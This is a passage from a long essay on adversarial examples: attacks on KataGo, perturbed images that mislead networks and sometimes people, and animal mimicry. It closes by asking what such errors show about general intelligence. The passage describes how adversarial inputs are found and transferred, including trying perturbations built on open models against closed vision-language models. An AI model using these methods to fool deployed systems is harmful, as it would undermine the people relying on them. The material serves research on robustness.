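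Wu suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is very large. Convolutional networks might be especially likely to learn such a rule, because they apply small filters across the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but it still lost to attacks that used rings. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, but Wu's explanation could still be right, because a transformer could also learn a local rule.

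Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that plays the same way and has the same weaknesses. If neither side tries to capture a ring, a rule that misjudges rings loses no games, so training doesn't correct it. The adversary then steers the game into positions that self-play rarely produced, which creates a distribution shift.

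### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. By May 2023 this had almost completely stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

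Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would meet many versions of the attack. For the second, they used the vision transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack beat each defence.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attack |
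|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won nearly every game against all the earlier adversaries if it looked ahead far enough. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

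The new attacks used rings of a slightly different shape or with different stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, and even a novice can quickly learn the general defence. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than the general defence. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

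In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and there were always more attacks to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training a program against a population of opponents with different strategies.

### Training image networks against attacks

The main defence for image networks is also to train them on attacks. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of

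the largest value of J(x + δ, y) for any δ within the limit ε

so the procedure has to search for a damaging perturbation before each adjustment of the weights. This greatly increases the cost. Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search makes training roughly eleven times as expensive. The network usually has to be larger as well, because it must give the right answer for every small variation of a picture and not only for the picture itself.

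Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient-sign method, which cut its error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as the linear example would suggest, since random changes rarely line up with the weights.

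Aleksander Madry and colleagues later used the stronger, repeated search to train a network on handwritten digits. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that small perturbations no longer had much effect when they attacked this network. The larger ones that worked often changed the digit itself, for example by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Perturbations made for similarly trained networks can also change people's judgements of photographs.

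This protection mainly covers the kind and size of perturbation used in training. Madry's team warned that other search methods could still fool their networks, including some that don't use the gradient.

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. If the dog and cat classifier has to withstand changes of 0.01 to each pixel, it must stop using a cue that was right more than 99% of the time, so its ordinary accuracy will fall unless the visible cues are just as good. Gorton and Lewis expect a similar loss if a network has to pack in fewer concepts to resist attacks. But Ilyas and colleagues show that in some cases a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists that ordinary training fails to find. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training even lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

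Collision tests by Garcia-Duran and colleagues showed that image networks were still vulnerable in 2026. The networks they tested estimate motion, so the results are a poor guide to how large vision-language models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would do. Outsiders can't see those models' weights, but they could develop a perturbation on an open model and try it on a closed one. A fair test would need new attacks designed for each model, because KataGo looked secure until someone trained a new adversary against it.

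## Whether the same stimuli fool machines, people and other animals

Reverse-phi patterns make both flies and trained networks detect motion in the opposite direction, so a single stimulus can fool very different systems. It is less obvious that adversarial inputs could do the same, because people usually find them by searching for one network's weaknesses. Experiments since 2018 show that adversarial images do affect people, which researchers had long assumed they did not, though the effect is usually small.

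### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a fifth of a second of random patterns that interrupted further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The team had perturbed some of the photographs so that a group of ten networks would choose the wrong label. All ten networks first blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, which made the perturbations less likely to rely on details people can't see. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice these changes, but with enough time they could still recognise the animal.

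Any perturbation makes a photograph harder to recognise, so the team also added each one upside down as a control. Flipping a perturbation kept its strength, but the flipped versions changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. The same was true of 16 of the 24 people who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage.

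Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the increase in errors, compared with the upside-down version, at 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of the increase may be because the perturbations covered useful details. When 50 other people judged cats and dogs without a time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

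Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures of things that were neither cats nor dogs, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog", and made them choose between those two labels. People chose the label that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, a result that covering up details can't easily explain.

### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, with maximum changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Nearly 1,200 people took part in three experiments. Each person saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

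In one experiment, both pictures might show the same omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The team sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices shifted with the question, which wouldn't happen if they were just picking the sharper or less damaged picture. About 56% of the time, averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose the picture that the networks would choose.

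With changes of at most 2 steps, the figure was 52%. A network that had played no part in the search chose the expected picture 85.3% of the time. To compare the two, suppose that the perturbation decides a share s of the choices and the rest are coin tosses. The expected picture then wins

s + (1 − s)/2

of the time. A result of 52% means that s is 4%, while 85.3% means that s is about 71%. Some people may not have been paying attention, which would make the human figure too low, but probably not by enough to close such a large gap.

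In Google DeepMind's own account of the research, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When people named what was in a single picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. The perturbation therefore influences a forced choice but rarely makes people misidentify a picture.

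People also found perturbations from a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of a picture, more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had more strong edges.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out what a network would call a strange picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, who could look for as long as they liked. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as, for example, a bagel or a pinwheel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, or objects with a misleading texture. In most of the experiments people guessed the network's label, but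 in one they said what the picture looked like.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98% across experiments. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that this measure can make weak agreement look strong. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

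Dujmović and colleagues went back to the data and calculated the average agreement instead.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
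| Match a label to one of eight pictures of coloured static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with machines is above chance throughout, but it could come from crude clues. A network labelled one picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is an easy choice for people if the other labels are "penguin" and "baseball". Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange glow. Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, with chance at 25%. The researchers picked the similar labels by eye to be hard to rule out, so some drop was inevitable. But the network had picked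 "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included all of these.

Agreement also depended on the choice of pictures. For the same ten categories, it was well above chance with the most recognisable pictures and below chance with the least recognisable ones, though the network was equally confident about both. When the team made their own pictures of coloured static, people did not match any of them to the network's label more often than chance.

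This reply greatly weakens the claim that people can generally read adversarial pictures as networks do, but it does not overturn the findings about perturbed photographs. Dujmović and colleagues accept Elsayed and colleagues' result while stressing that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. An easy set of labels also cannot explain the omelette experiment, in which people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. The photograph studies still show a real bias of a few percentage points.

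### Perturbations that people do notice

Perturbations generated with a network trained to resist attacks can have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), online volunteers saw perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With the largest perturbations, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations were designed to suggest a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

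The limit on these perturbations applied to the total change in the picture. If spread evenly, the largest would shift every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, more than the 16-step maximum in the omelette experiment. A resistant network relies less on faint patterns, so the search has to alter features that people also use.

Whether these pictures fool anyone is debatable. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the original label, because they assume the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. That assumption is harder to defend when most people give a new answer. If a photograph of a dog now contains a recognisable bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer. In an extreme example, *L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar perturbations to help people learn categories, describes a picture in which something like a whole extra antelope appeared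 in the foreground.

Even resistant networks don't categorise pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four resistant networks disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with no time limit. The networks predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while other people's majority choice predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

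The two networks gave opposite answers for every picture, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice, and their average had to be about 50%. The scores are therefore weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, though they do show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other resistant networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

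### Pictures made to drive the brain

Researchers can also search for pictures that change brain activity. They train a network to predict how part of a brain responds to pictures, then look for a picture with a high predicted response. They still have to test the prediction on a living brain.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while the monkeys looked at ordinary photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to perturb new photographs, aiming to excite one recording site without affecting its neighbours. The next day they measured the responses to the perturbed photographs.

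One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. A second site averaged 252, slightly above its previous maximum of 223, and a third averaged 152, within its previous range. Other sites changed much less, and the measured effects were generally weaker and less precise than the network predicted. At the level of a few cells, the first site's response resembles the response to a supernormal stimulus. But the researchers did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different, and they could barely see the changes to the photographs themselves.

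Researchers have also used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to measure people's responses. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimised whole pictures to excite each of five brain regions. Four of the regions responded more to the pictures made for them than to pictures made for the others. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one of the two participants, but only in the face region for the other. *NeuroVolve* (2025) reports that generated pictures also activated the amygdala, which is not primarily visual, in people whose data had not been used to design the pictures.

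Other results are only predictions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised a picture to activate the face region in a computer model of the brain. The model predicted that the region would respond about four times as strongly to this picture as to a photograph of a face, but nobody has shown the picture to a person in a scanner. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also used models fitted to brain recordings, to test perturbations too small for people to notice, and acknowledges that their effect on real brain responses is unknown. The macaque predictions were too high, so these may well be too.

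### Animals that might cheat each other's eyes

Little of this work tests how other animals behave. Veerabadran and colleagues describe one exception from 2020, in which Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to face-selective cells in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted, but the alterations were easy to see.

In *Sensory cheating*, Laan and de Polavieja (2018) asked whether evolution could produce something like an adversarial pattern on an animal's body. When two animals compete, the smaller often backs down, so each would benefit from looking bigger. The researchers trained a small network to estimate the height of simulated birds in natural scenes. They then repeatedly changed the birds' colours in whatever way most increased the network's estimate.

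The birds developed stronger edges, darker centres and unusual colours, and all of them appeared larger. Patterns developed against one network also worked on four others that Laan and de Polavieja had trained separately. The team could also make a pattern that worked at every distance they tested. A large bird still looked larger than a small one, perhaps because it had more pixels to alter. The team concludes that size could remain an honest signal even if every animal exaggerates.

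That comparison holds only if all the birds have had the same chance to cheat. When a pattern first appears, a small bird that has it might look larger than a bigger bird without it. The network also never adapted to the cheating, as real receivers might, and the search used the network's weights, which natural selection can't do. The researchers suggest that the bright colours of male guppies may work partly in this way on females, but they tested no fish.

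### A bee classifier meets bee mimics

Mimicry that evolved to deceive animals can also deceive a machine. In *Artificial intelligence versus natural selection*, Bhuiyan, Carney and Chellappan (2022) used photographs taken by the public to train one network to tell bees from other insects and another to tell bumble bees from other bees. The networks' best accuracies on new photographs were 91.71% and 88.86%, respectively. The researchers then tested them on harmless insects that mimic bees, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows how often the networks were right, averaged over versions trained and tested in colour and in greyscale.

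| Insect | Labelled "not a bee" | Labelled "not a bumble bee" |
|---|---|---|
| Robber flies that mimic bees | 18% | 47% |
| Hoverflies that mimic bees | 21% | 98% |
| Tachinid flies that mimic bees | 22% | 83% |
| Tachinid flies that are not mimics | 69% | 96% |
| Beetles that mimic bees | 44% | 84% |
| Beetles that are not mimics | 83% | 84% |
| Moths that mimic bees | 54% | 76% |
| Moths and butterflies that are not mimics | 96% | 73% |

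The bee network misclassified most of the mimetic flies as bees. The bumble bee network did much better on hoverflies, probably because many of them resemble honey bees rather than bumble bees.

Robber flies fooled both networks most often. Those tested belong to a genus that hunts bees, and Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that their disguise is so good because it deceives both their predators and their prey. The evidence for this is thin, because the test included only three species from that genus and no ordinary robber flies for comparison. The bee network also misclassified 31% of the non-mimetic tachinid flies as bees, so some of its errors have nothing to do with mimicry.

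A network trained without mimics is much like a young bird that has met bees but no mimics. Great tits got better at spotting printed mimics with practice, so it would be fairer to train the bee network on labelled mimics before testing whether mimics can still fool it.

### Why some deceptions carry over

A mimic has to deceive many receivers, from different angles and in different light, which favours cues that most receivers use. An adversarial input may only have to fool one network, so it can exploit quirks that no other receiver shares.

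Elsayed and colleagues made an informal observation that fits this explanation. They perturbed a photograph of a cat towards "dog" using one to ten networks. The more networks they used, the more dog-like the result looked to people.

An attack that fools several networks may still go unnoticed by people. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared how visible people found various attacks with how many networks those attacks fooled, and concluded that neither measure can substitute for the other.

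| | Natural mimicry | Supernormal stimuli | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Nobody. Natural selection keeps the variants that deceive best | Often nobody, as with asphalt that attracts mayflies. Sometimes an experimenter | A person, using a search program |
| What they know about the receiver | Nothing. Variants simply succeed or fail | An experimenter can watch how the animal responds | Often every weight in the network, otherwise its answers to test inputs |
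| How visible the change is to people | Often obvious, as in hoverflies that only roughly resemble wasps. People may miss imitation scents | Usually obvious, as with a giant egg. People can't easily see polarised light | Anything from almost invisible to a conspicuous patch |
| Whether it transfers to other receivers | Often, including to networks trained on the model species. Receivers differ in how close a copy must be | Only to receivers with a similar preference. Most dragonflies in one test ignored polarising trays | Often to similar networks. Usually weakly to people, but strongly when larger changes come from a resistant network |

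## What being fooled shows about general intelligence

A novice can quickly learn to stop the ring attack that beats KataGo, and an image network can label a photograph of a dog "cat" after changes too faint for people to see. Errors like these have led some critics to argue that such systems are not really intelligent. The argument has three steps:

1. The system makes an error that nobody who had the relevant concept would make.
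2. It therefore lacks the concept.
3. A system that lacks such concepts lacks general intelligence.

### The argument at its strongest

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that even classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a set of false house fronts that looks real only from the road. The classifiers work well on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures that would almost never occur naturally.

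"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, but it drew no conclusion about general intelligence. Its systems sorted digits and photographs, and nobody thought they were generally intelligent. The paper also called it "somewhat misguided" to criticise deep networks for being fooled this way, because a deep network can at least represent a rule that resists attacks, while a simple linear classifier can't.

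The best evidence about general intelligence in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) comes from transfer tests, which change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the skill survives. In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. According to a popular video, DeepMind's system had realised it should dig a tunnel through the wall. But a more advanced system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that these systems had no concept of a wall, and that crediting them with one was what animal psychologists call an overattribution.

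Transfer tests support the second step better than adversarial pictures do. Anyone who understands Breakout can still play when the paddle is slightly higher, but this change causes trouble for game-playing systems, and testers don't have to search for a special height. Language systems had similar problems. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to short passages, the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering networks fell from 75% to 36%.

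Sometimes an error also shows which rule a system has learned. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, but all the training examples were even. When given 15 (1111 in binary), the networks returned 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had apparently learned to copy the other digits and always end with 0.

Marcus also cited a 3D-printed turtle that a network had labelled a rifle, and wrote that "no healthy human being" would make that mistake. He concluded that deep learning needs help from other techniques to reach general intelligence. But his examples were the narrow systems of 2017, and a system that plays Atari games would lack general intelligence even if nobody could fool it. The errors are relevant to the third step only as a reason to predict that later systems built in similar ways would be just as superficial.

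### People are fooled too

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reply in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Nobody concludes that people who see the illusion lack the concept of length, let alone general intelligence. A perceptual error can arise before the perceiver applies any concept, so the second step doesn't follow from the first.

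This reply answers the turtle example but not the Breakout one, since people still understand a game when the paddle moves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat Marcus's charge of overattribution as a claim about adversarial examples, but Marcus based it mainly on the transfer tests.

### Real patterns and unfair comparisons

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner argues that we can't assume a network is wrong about an adversarial picture. The experiment with mislabelled pictures showed that the perturbation can contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Buckner asks why only patterns that people can see should count towards intelligence.

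This is a good defence of the network's method but a weaker one of its answer. A pattern that usually accompanies cats stops being a sign of a cat once an attacker adds it to a picture of a dog. The picture still shows a dog, and the user wanted to know which animal was in it. The network used a cue that is usually reliable, as a toad does when it mistakes an *Epomis* larva for prey.

Buckner also questions whether the comparison with people is fair. Psychologists have tested children on a caregiver's lap and then compared them with chimpanzees that faced strangers through Plexiglas. Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of how people think. A person shown an adversarial picture can take a second look and decide that it looks like a bagel but is only a pattern. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, so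 it may correctly label what the picture looks like but have no way to indicate that it is only a pattern.

Buckner relied partly on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess a network's labels, but that evidence is weaker now that the later reanalysis has found that average agreement was often low. The point about fairness still holds, since people also make more errors when they see a picture only briefly. A better comparison would use systems that can reconsider a picture and answer in their own words, as current vision-language models can.

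### One error among many abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue mainly against the third step. They define general intelligence much as the first section did, and they see no way to combine its many abilities into a single score without arbitrarily choosing how much each one counts. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle might place a system far below people on a single scale, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake only reveals a weak spot in one of them. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, sometimes at the same kind of task.

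Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that odd errors on their own don't rule out general intelligence. Their definition implies that errors would still count against it if they stopped a system from reaching many of its goals. We don't need a single scale to see that a system that fails at nearly everything is less general than one that fails at a few things.

Some abilities matter more than others because more tasks depend on them. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones affects only Go, but a system that can't follow a line through a tangle will have trouble with wiring diagrams, mazes and microscope images of nerve cells.

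### Are illusions a fair comparison?

The forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* argues that illusions are the human version of a neural network's failures on unfamiliar inputs. A commenter objects that illusions cause only a few kinds of error, which people can understand and easily catch. Adversarial pictures, by contrast, seem able to cause almost any error, many are hard to detect, and solving one kind tends to reveal another.

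Known adversarial examples outnumber known illusions partly because of how each is found. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that people craft illusions by hand, while algorithms generate adversarial examples. Searches have also found pictures that mislead people, but fooling people takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary network, so search effort doesn't explain the whole difference.

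Stability is a doubtful advantage. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, so feedback can't remove this error from perception. People protect themselves by no longer believing what they see. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on whether people recognise their errors and machines don't.

Watanabe (2026) tested something close to this in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, making new drawings of 25 classical illusions and showing them to two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some questions asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. Others gave the true answer and then asked which line looks longer even so. The table shows how often the models gave the illusory answer.

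| Model | Asked what is true | Told the truth, then asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% |

The words "even so" encourage a model to name one of the lines, so Watanabe also reversed each illusion to favour the other answer. After Sonnet was told the truth, 85% of its answers that named a side followed the illusion with thinking on. A model that always preferred one side would score 50%, and Haiku with thinking off scored close to that.

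Sonnet's answers thus distinguish how something looks from how it is, which Buckner suggested earlier networks might be unable to do. People make the same distinction when they recognise an illusion. But Sonnet may have learned to do this from descriptions of famous illusions. Both models reported a triangle in a Kanizsa figure altered so that people would not see one. Watanabe's data can't show whether the models experience anything like an illusion or have learned how people describe one. The test also used illusions that fool people, so it doesn't show whether models recognise their own errors.

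### How much a single error is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. To calculate it, divide the probability of the finding under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. Suppose that optimised inputs can fool 99% of narrow systems and 95% of general ones. These figures are invented, but attackers have found weaknesses even in superhuman Go programs. The ratio is

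0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

If a system was equally likely to be narrow or general beforehand, the probability that it is narrow is now

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

We therefore learn almost nothing about which kind of system it is from finding that someone can fool it. Collecting more examples doesn't help much. Ten independent findings of this strength would raise the probability to about 60%, but ten adversarial pictures for the same network are far from independent, because they mostly exploit the same weakness.

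Finding a system that nobody could fool would be more informative. On the same figures, 1% of narrow systems and 5% of general ones would be impossible to fool, so the probability that the system is narrow would fall to about 17%. But proving that nobody can fool a system is hard, as the history of KataGo's defences shows.

Suppose someone corrects the system and then tests it on a slightly different example. If 80% of narrow systems and 20% of general ones repeat the mistake, a repeated mistake raises the probability that the system is narrow from 50% to 80%. These figures are also invented, and generality is a matter of degree, but they show why it is better to study what happens after an error than to count errors.

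### Noticing, correcting and checking

A system that can detect its own likely errors can stop or ask for help. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the average young adult at this task, but the models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. The details they gave as reasons tended to fit their verdict, whether or not it was correct.

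In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 85 pictures that take more than a glance to understand. The tasks included counting tangled loops of rope and finding a path through a hedge maze. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while making each answer cost nearly a hundred times as much. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found that thinking did not consistently help models with photographs of real-world illusions.

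None of these studies tested learning from a correction, which is different from thinking for longer. Pond frogs attacked far fewer bombardier beetles after a single encounter with a similar-looking assassin bug. KataGo still lost to slightly different rings after long training on ring positions, which is stronger evidence that its skill is narrow than its first loss was. One could similarly test a vision-language model by showing it where it miscounted one tangle of rope and then giving it another.

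A second source of evidence helps more. When Zhang and colleagues let Fable 5 write and run its own image-processing code, its score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. But a second source is only useful if the system can judge when to trust it. In one maze, an agent based on Claude used code that misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent looked at the resulting image, which showed the route running through the hedge, and accepted the route.

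In the same study, an agent based on GPT-5.5 clearly understood the concept it needed but miscounted. It had to find the number of enclosed regions in a network of strands and beads, and it used a correct formula, strands minus beads plus one. But its code found 67 strands and 56 beads, when the picture had 77 and 68, so it answered 12 instead of 10. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the agent didn't know what an enclosed region was.

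### The Riemann hypothesis and the tangled rope

AI from the same period can help settle one of the best-known problems in mathematics and still fail to count loops of rope. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The visual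 tests used publicly available models, which may differ from the version of Claude behind the proof.

Judging how widely such failures spread requires tests of many abilities. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 34 visual abilities. The table compares published human scores with those of GPT-6 Astra, which did best of the six on most abilities.

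| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra also outperformed the specialised systems chosen for comparison at detecting objects and reasoning about driving scenes. Its weaknesses don't extend to most of what it can do. This counts heavily against the third step of the argument, because it shows that a system can make errors that few people would make and still reach many kinds of goals.

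Results look worse on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 questions that people find easy. Given three tries at each question, GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% of them right at least once, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. All three times, it read the made-up word "cirto" in a comic-style speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". It had apparently taken a shortcut by relying on what such a bubble would normally contain.

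Su and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes the gap look larger than it would in everyday use. They kept a question only if three people all answered it correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. Zhao and colleagues did roughly the reverse, keeping photographs that had misled people at first sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of their questions about these photographs correctly. Neither set gives a fair overall comparison of people and models, because the choice of pictures partly determines which of them does badly.

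Some of the failures are also shrinking quickly. On the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 84%. Counting scores rose only from 10.7% to 27.5%. The older model's poor line tracing was therefore a poor guide to what the next model could do.

The defenders' comparison with illusions also has limits. The Müller-Lyer illusion affects judgements about certain lines, while the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without tools failed at most kinds of counting, tracing and comparing in the study. Failures this broad would seriously limit a system that had to inspect wiring or look for small signs of disease in a scan.

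Models may do better at mathematics than at counting tangled ropes partly because proofs can be checked. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a system that writes proofs in it can detect its errors and try again. There is no comparable check for a count of ropes, and the models are bad at detecting such mistakes themselves. Marcus may have been partly right that deep learning would need other techniques, since a proof checker is a conventional program. But the errors of 2017 did not show how far systems built largely on deep learning could go.

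## What matching an animal's performance shows about general intelligence

Classifying pictures is a small sample of what a honeybee does, and a network may do it in a different way. So a network that classifies pictures as well as a bee may still not be as intelligent as a bee, and its score doesn't show that more computing power will take its successors past mice and then people. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky suggested asking whether AI systems from before 2020 seemed "as smart as insects", since the large ones were about the size of a honeybee's brain.

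### Equal scores, different rules

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory tests for rats and mice into maps made of text characters. A language model moves around each map and has to work out the goal from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents. The rodent figure is an estimate from published experiments with different procedures, and the model's figure uses the best of three ways of displaying each map.

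In the water maze, a mouse uses landmarks to remember the location of a platform hidden below the surface, then swims to it. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol, so a program that heads for any goal symbol it can see finds the platform every time. A language model still has to discover what the symbol means, but it doesn't need to remember where the platform is, as a mouse does.

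Bugaud also tested a simple program that learns which actions bring rewards. It scored 100% on a task that involves moving to another compartment to avoid something unpleasant, which rats manage about 70% of the time. Tested only on that task, it would have ranked above a rat, but it scored 0% in every maze.

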